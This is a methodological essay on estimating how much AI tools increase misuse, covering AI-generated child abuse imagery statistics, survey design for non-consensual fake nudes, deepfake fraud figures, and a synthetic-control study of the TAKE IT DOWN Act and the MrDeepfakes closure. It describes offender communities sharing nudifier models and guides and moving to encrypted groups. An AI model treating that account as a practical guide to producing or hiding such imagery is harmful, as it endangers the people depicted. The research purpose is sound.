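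The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) cautions in its *Executive Summary IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) that its findings do not measure global prevalence. One reason is that they depend on how the IWF searches. Its *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes a team of 17 analysts who respond to reports and also search for material themselves. If they spend a month on forums that specialise in AI images, the count will rise even if offenders are no more active. Finding or missing a few large collections could also noticeably change a year's total, since the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* says that 245 reports from 2024 led to 7,644 images, about 31 per report.

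Analysts can also count an AI-made image only if they recognise it as one. In 2024 they recorded an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata suggested it was. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) later described a broader test that included obvious mistakes in the picture. A broader test would raise the count, while more realistic images would lower it. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), the chief executive writes that experts can often identify an AI image only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. If offenders made 5,000 AI images one year and 8,000 the next, and analysts recognised 80% of them in the first year and 50% in the second, the count would be 4,000 in both years. The fall in still images counted in 2025 could partly reflect a drop in recognition.

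Changes in law and in how images are classified also affect the figures. Companies find much abuse material by scanning their own services, and an EU rule that let them do so was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse: now cannot be the moment the EU downs tools*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) warned that companies would then be unsure whether they could search for this material. If they stop scanning, reports to hotlines may fall while abuse continues. New categories can raise the figures. In October 2025 the IWF created an "exploitative" category for harmful images that fall short of the criminal standard. Within about two months it held more than 72,000 images, some of which analysts had previously classed as lawful.

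The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe legal class, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The IWF concludes that offenders use AI to create more violent content, but the two groups may come from different sources, since many of the other videos are ones that children recorded of themselves. For stills, the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI images were more likely than others to be in Category A (23% against 15%) and also in Category C, the least severe class (64% against 50%). These categories describe what a picture shows and don't measure harm to a child, so an AI image of a child who does not exist can be in a more severe category than a photograph of a real child being abused.

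None of these counts measures what offenders would have done without AI tools. The uplift would be smaller if AI images replaced photographs of real abuse, but the IWF rejects the idea that AI material diverts offenders from other abuse. Its total of confirmed reports rose by 7% in 2025, which is weak support for that view because the total also depends on search effort.

### Asking victims

Surveys can reach people who never contacted a hotline. The ten-country survey that found a 2.2% rate of AI-made intimate images had over 16,000 respondents, and a simple random sample of that size would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Careless answers are a bigger problem than chance. If 1% of people who had never experienced this said yes by mistake or as a joke, they would make up nearly half of the positive answers. The survey probably also missed some victims, because many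 never learn that a picture exists.

What a survey can show depends on how its questions are worded. "Has anyone ever made a fake nude picture of you?" also covers old photo edits. People may be unable to answer "Has anyone used AI to make one?" because they don't know how the picture was made. A question about the past 12 months tracks change better than one about a whole lifetime, since a lifetime figure can keep rising after abuse has peaked. To estimate uplift, researchers could ask about AI-made and conventionally edited pictures separately, include a "don't know" option, and repeat the same questions every year.

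Since 2025, Report Remove, a British helpline run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the charity Childline, has let under-18s who report a sexual image of themselves say that they believe it was faked. The option covers AI, nudification tools, computer-generated imagery and other editing. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports involved suspected fakes in 2025, and 420 did in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the imagery was criminal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

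Reports roughly doubled on an annual basis, and they came from children who had found a picture or feared its spread. But the option was new in 2025, so some children may have reported fakes that year without using it. Sexual extortion reports from British children also passed their 2025 total in the first half of 2026. Several kinds of abuse may have grown together, or more children may have heard of the helpline. The share of all Report Remove cases that involve suspected fakes, which was about a fifth in 2025 (397 of 1,894), would help separate these explanations.

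### Incident databases and fraud losses

Incident databases mostly collect cases that journalists have covered, so they overrepresent famous people and new techniques. If the press reports 1% of cases one year and 3% two years later, a database's count will triple even if the number of cases stays the same. Once deepfakes stop being news, the count may fall for the same reason.

Some conclusions from such a collection can hold despite this bias. Kapoor and Narayanan analysed 78 political deepfakes and judged that the threat of AI-made election misinformation was overhyped, partly because "cheap fakes", made without AI, were far more common. Journalists have probably paid more attention to deepfakes than to mislabelled old photographs, so correcting for the press's preference for novelty would strengthen that finding. Material that spreads in private messages is a more serious gap, because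 neither journalists nor researchers see it.

Fraud figures are harder to interpret because a few large losses can dominate them. If recorded deepfake losses in a year came to $100 million, the $25 million that Arup lost would be a quarter of the total, and the trend would depend on whether one company had disclosed its loss. Small losses may be missed because someone who sent money after a phone call usually has no recording. Neither the victim nor the bank can then tell whether the voice was cloned, and the case may be recorded as ordinary impersonation.

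Many of the remaining figures come from companies that sell detection or identity checks. They see attempts that nobody else sees, which makes their data valuable, but they also benefit when customers are worried. A vendor that finds 3 deepfakes per million checks one year and 30 the next can truthfully advertise a 900% increase, although the new rate is only 0.003%. Part of the rise may also come from a better detector or from false alarms. Buyers should ask for the number of checks, the false positive rate and the share of attempts that succeeded. Blocked attempts cost the customer nothing, so multiplying all attempts by the average loss from a successful fraud greatly overstates the total loss.

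Even an accurate total for deepfake fraud would overstate how much AI tools add, since many of those fraudsters would otherwise have used email or their own voices. Investigators could compare the share of targets who paid, and how much they paid, in similar frauds with and without cloned voices. The comparison would be imperfect because fraudsters may save cloned voices for their richest targets.

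### What researchers could randomise

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems by giving a tool to randomly chosen people and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a real laboratory. The researchers tested whether AI models that did well on biology tests would help beginners with practical work. They registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. Help from the models made no significant difference to how many of the 153 novices completed a core set of tasks.

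The trial could easily have missed a small effect. If the groups were the same size and half of the comparison group succeeded at a task, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the success rate to about 72%. It was still much better evidence about uplift than a benchmark score, because it measured what people could do with the tool.

A similar trial of NCII or fraud is unlikely. Researchers cannot give nudifiers to random members of the public and count the victims, because the victims would not have agreed to take part. The tools are also so easy to get that the comparison group could use them too. Few participants would commit a crime during the study, and those who did would have good reason to hide it.

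Hong and colleagues tested ability, which makes sense when the work is difficult and most people fail. But making a fake nude picture now takes a phone and a few minutes, so lack of ability no longer stops many people. The important unknown is how many people choose to do it because it has become easy, and a trial in which researchers assign the task cannot measure that.

Partial designs could still estimate some of the terms in the uplift equation. Researchers could recruit adults with no editing experience and randomly give them either an AI tool or ordinary photo-editing software. Each participant would have an hour to put a consenting volunteer's face into a harmless scene, and judges who did not know which tool was used would rate the results. If the AI group took two minutes and most of the other group failed, that would be strong evidence that AI had removed a barrier, but it would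 not show how many more people offend as a result.

For fraud, a company could extend the fake phishing emails that many firms already send their staff. Employees would agree in advance to occasional security tests. With a manager's permission and no real money at stake, the company would then call some employees in the manager's cloned voice and make the same call to others in an unfamiliar voice. The difference in compliance between the two groups would be an estimate of how much the clone increases the chance that a call succeeds. This estimate might be too low for real fraud, because staff who have agreed to tests are more alert than a grandparent at home.

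A platform could also introduce a new filter for a random half of its accounts and record how many users give up after a refusal. Withholding the filter from the other half would be hard to defend if it was ready for everyone, but easier if engineers were introducing it in stages anyway. The platform could not follow users who left for another site, so it would overestimate the misuse prevented. Comparing places or sites before and after a law or closure can capture some of that movement, but these comparisons lack random assignment.

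### Sexual imagery and elections

The main reason to think AI has greatly increased the amount of sexual abuse imagery is that there was no good substitute. Before these tools, someone who wanted a realistic nude picture of a classmate needed editing skill or money. The people who asked Grok for sexualised pictures in January would very probably have made far fewer by hand. Nearly all of those pictures are probably uplift compared with a world without AI image tools, but the figure is lower, by an unknown amount, compared with a world in which only Grok had refused, because other nudifiers were available. The rise in realistic AI videos in the IWF's figures, from almost none in 2024 to thousands in 2025, also suggests that AI has greatly increased the amount of this imagery.

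The increase is smaller for CSAM as a whole. In 2025, AI-made images were 1% of the criminal images the IWF recorded, and AI videos were about 5% of the criminal videos. These shares are probably too low because analysts miss some AI material, but most of what the IWF finds is still photographs and recordings of real children. The claim that AI tools greatly increase misuse is therefore strongest for fake nudes of adults and for AI video, and weaker for the total volume of CSAM.

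People who wanted to deceive voters could already write a false story, mislabel an old clip or edit a recording by hand. The experiment by Barari and colleagues suggests that viewers would have believed a written lie about as often as a deepfake. This result and the large number of fakes made without AI make it plausible that AI's added effect on elections has so far been smaller than many people feared. However, the evidence covers only belief and the number of fakes, and nobody has measured the effect on votes. A fake released the night before a close election could affect the result even if the average deepfake changes nothing, and an average deception rate or a count of 78 cases would not show that effect.

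## Natural experiments on laws and site closures

When a legislature passes a law or a website closes, some people feel the effects and others do not. In a natural experiment, researchers compare the two groups. Because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups, they need a good reason to believe that both would have changed in the same way without the law or closure.

Suppose a state bans nudifiers, and reports of fake nudes there fall from 200 to 150 a year. In a neighbouring state without a ban, reports fall from 200 to 170. The estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 20, because the other 30 would probably have happened anyway. The estimate is wrong if something else, such as a new helpline, affected reports in only one state.

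### How a synthetic control works

Often no single neighbour is similar enough, so researchers combine several into a weighted average called a synthetic control. Suppose a forum's deepfake section receives 100, 110 and 120 posts in three successive weeks. A small section for ordinary pornography receives 50, 60 and 70, and a large one receives 150, 160 and 170. The average of the two ordinary sections matches the deepfake section in all three weeks, so it can serve as the control. After a law passes, the ordinary sections receive 80 and 180 posts in the fourth week. Their average of 130 is the estimate of what the deepfake section would have received without the law. If it receives 150, the law's estimated effect is 20 extra posts.

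In general, if Yₜ is the activity in the affected section in week t, and Yⱼₜ is the activity in unaffected section j, the gap is

Yₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ.

The weights wⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A program finds the weights that minimize the gaps before the law, then keeps those weights fixed.

To judge whether a gap after the law could be due to chance, researchers run placebo tests. They pretend that the law affected each of the other sections in turn and build a control for it. For every section, they divide the average squared gap after the law by the average squared gap before it, because a section that was always hard to predict will have large gaps afterwards too. If the deepfake section has the largest ratio of 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. With ten sections, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.10.

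### The House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) used this method to study two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had indicated he would sign. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. If these events deterred people, sexual deepfakes on other sites should have declined compared with other pornography there.

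The researchers collected data on 48 weeks of activity, 23 of them after the vote, from the anonymous message board 4chan and two sites they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with a section for fakes of well-known adults. Website B is an image site where users tag their posts. On 4chan, the researchers counted posts on a board for adult requests. They read the text of 1,000 of its opening posts and judged that 86% asked for fake sexual images of real people, often girlfriends, coworkers or classmates. They used each site's other pornographic sections as controls.

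| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
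| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Website A's gain was about half of the deepfake section's average weekly posts, while the gain in "AI-generated" posts on Website B was about 11% of that section's average. "Celebrities" posts fell short of their control by about 13% of their average, but the placebo tests gave similar results often enough that the shortfall could be due to chance. The researchers dropped the contributor figures for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" because no mix of other sections matched their past figures well.

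Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant at a p-value of 0.10 because that was the lowest value possible with ten boards. The result is inconclusive by the usual threshold of 0.05.

The tags on Website B are another source of doubt. If the law led users to tag a fake picture of an actress "AI-generated" instead of "Celebrities", one section would grow and the other shrink even if users posted no extra pictures. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. "AI-generated" posts may also show invented people, whom the Act does not protect.

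### A signal and a closure, but little enforcement

The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the study cannot separate their effects. It is also unclear whether the bill caused the closure. The site's notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), attributed the closure to data loss and the permanent withdrawal of a service provider. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported at the time that the reason was unknown. If the provider left because of the bill, the closure was part of the law's effect. If it left for another reason, the law might have deterred some people while former MrDeepfakes users replaced them on the other sites.

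Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, explain that the criminal ban on publishing took effect on 19 May 2025, so it covered about 19 of the study's 23 weeks. The Act did not require platforms to remove images until May 2026, so the study did not test the 48-hour removal rule. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes the first seizure of a domain under the Act, in June 2026. The study is therefore evidence of how people responded to a new law before they had seen much enforcement.

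That rule may make little difference on two of the three sites. Website A offers no formal way to request removal, and its hosting records point to Belize. Posts on 4chan usually disappear within days anyway. Website B seems to comply with requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material.

### Other explanations for the rise

The controls consist of ordinary pornography, so they do not reflect improvements in AI tools, such as the open-weight video generators released in 2025. Better tools could have lifted the deepfake sections above their controls without any law or closure.

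The timing on two sites fits this explanation. Website A's deepfake section was below its control in late 2024, began to rise relative to it in mid-March and was clearly above it by mid-April, before the House vote. The 4chan board was also below its control before the vote and above it afterwards. Steadily faster growth would produce much the same pattern. A better control would include AI-made pictures of invented characters, because improved tools would affect those too but the Act would not.

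Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users of Website A may have anticipated the law, which the Senate had already passed. Another possible cause is Britain's 16 March deadline for sites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with that date as the start. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio used in the placebo tests rose from 79 to 635.

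They treat this as a sign that the result is robust. It does confirm that Website A's deepfake section outgrew the others. But the ratio probably rose because the "before" period no longer included the weeks when the section was already growing faster than the others. That suggests the growth began around March, so the closure in May could not have started it.

An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and its boards may have recovered at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the vote on 28 April.

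The law may also have affected the sections used as controls. It covers real intimate images published without consent, which may well appear in sections such as Website B's "Voyeur". If it scared people away from those sections, the controls are too low and the estimated gains too high. Posts that move from a control section to the deepfake section also inflate the estimate. If the control is a single section and 50 posts a week move from it to the deepfake section, the estimated gain is 100, because the control falls by 50 while the deepfake section rises by 50. Newcomers from MrDeepfakes may also have posted in the ordinary sections, which would raise the controls and make the estimated gains too low.

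### Displacement and growth

Displacement means people continue the same activity somewhere else. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly displaced activity, but they also describe clear net growth. To distinguish displacement from net growth, researchers need the total across all sites, including the one that closed. For example, if MrDeepfakes had 500 posts a week and the other sites gained 300 between them, the total fell by 200 even if every remaining site grew, whereas a gain of 900 would mean the total rose by 400.

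The study has no weekly figures for MrDeepfakes, but it cites an earlier count of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors, or about 134 posts a week over the site's seven years. Website A's weekly posts alone rose by 737. Website A also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors in 23 weeks, more than the 1,880 counted on MrDeepfakes in total, although someone who returned after two months without posting could count twice. Most of Website A's growth probably came from somewhere other than MrDeepfakes, unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier by the end or many of its visitors who had never posted began to do so.

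Researchers could test for displacement more directly by looking for the same usernames or files on both sites. If MrDeepfakes contributors began posting on Website A in May, that would be good evidence of displacement. New contributors posting new images would suggest growth. Checking the files matters because users may have re-uploaded old fakes after MrDeepfakes's archive disappeared. That would still harm the women shown, but it would not mean people were making more fakes.

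According to the affidavit in the United States District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026), someone registered a second address for CFAKE, a celebrity deepfake site, nine days after MrDeepfakes closed. The operators may have wanted to attract MrDeepfakes users or to have a backup in case the authorities seized the first address.

Displacement has followed other restrictions. MrDeepfakes launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. In 2018, Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking, and two large sex-advertising sites closed two weeks later. A study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe, found that advertisements and visits increased on offshore sites within months and that the closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Research on other bans is more mixed,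 and some studies found less activity and toxicity on the platform that imposed the ban. A ban can still reduce total activity if only some users move.

### How forums adapt

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined how people who make these images help one another. It analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running 4chan discussion and 78,308 Reddit posts and comments, all from June to November 2025. On 4chan, people shared models, training files and guides. About 5% of the Reddit posts and comments mentioned a commercial nudifier, and two thirds of those included a referral link.

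In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai removed models of real people. Mentions on 4chan of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues describe as possible displacement. One user wrote that people now had to make new celebrity models privately. But the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so these mentions can't be compared with their level before it. The June data also cover only 22 days, so the monthly count would have risen by about 40% in July even at a constant daily rate.

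In the study, only 62 of 17,702 requests for generated images on 4chan received a reply that the researchers counted as fulfilling the request. They may have missed some, and they studied a different board from the one Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. Still, 3,294 extra posts a week on a request board could mean far fewer than 3,294 extra images.

Some people learned to make the images themselves. Among users who posted under a name, 71 began sharing generated content during the study, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who taught or shared resources. Medeiros and colleagues recommend disrupting these teachers. To judge whether that would help, researchers would also need to know how many users had the same contact but never began making images.

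Many users knew about the TAKE IT DOWN Act but dismissed it. In October 2025, one asked whether it had led to any arrests over posts, and another answered no. Such comments are weak evidence that the law deterred nobody, because anyone it deterred would no longer be posting. Some long-standing members said they shared material in private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they thought the law did not apply there. A fall in public posts could therefore also reflect users moving to private groups.

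Reddit mentions of the most-discussed nudifier fell sharply after the company behind it changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could end rewards and remove users' credits. Promoters had been earning credits for recruiting customers, so the loss of that incentive is a plausible cause. But some users moved to other apps, and fewer mentions do not necessarily mean fewer images.

### Evidence from stronger enforcement

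The FTC began enforcing the removal duty in May 2026. It sent 12 "nudify" sites warning letters telling them to comply immediately (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). In September, Manhattan prosecutors seized 12 sites with fake sexual images of about 1,200 people. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with one woman's complaint, that nobody had been charged and that many similar sites remained. The same month, a court sentenced the first person convicted under the Act to 15 years in prison (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026).

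No study of how these actions affected misuse seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the available traffic figures mostly describe an earlier period. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten leading nudifier sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. Visits to Clothoff, one of the best-known, had more than doubled from its earlier monthly average. If Clothoff was among the ten and had been near that average six months before, the other nine lost about 600,000 visits between them, and tracking Clothoff alone would have made a shift between sites look like overall growth.

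ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 nudifier sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. Indicator covered far fewer sites and counted visits rather than visitors, so the two figures are not evidence of a fourfold increase. Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, which covers August 2025 to March 2026, describes the services as adaptive despite regulation. None of these reports estimates what traffic would have been without the law. Some nudifier traffic also comes from people who keep their images private, whom the criminal ban does not cover.

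The seizures could support a better natural experiment than the House vote did. The application for the June warrant was under seal, so most users could not have prepared for the seizure. Researchers could track the surviving deepfake sites before and after it, using AI-made images of invented people as a control. They would still have to separate the effect of the June seizure from that of the removal duty that began about three weeks earlier.

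Researchers could also compare the 12 sites that received FTC warning letters with similar sites that did not. The FTC probably did not choose the 12 at random, so researchers would need to match the two groups on earlier traffic and check whether visitors moved from the warned sites to the others. The removal duty itself may be harder to study because, as Techdirt notes, the Act does not require platforms to publish transparency reports.
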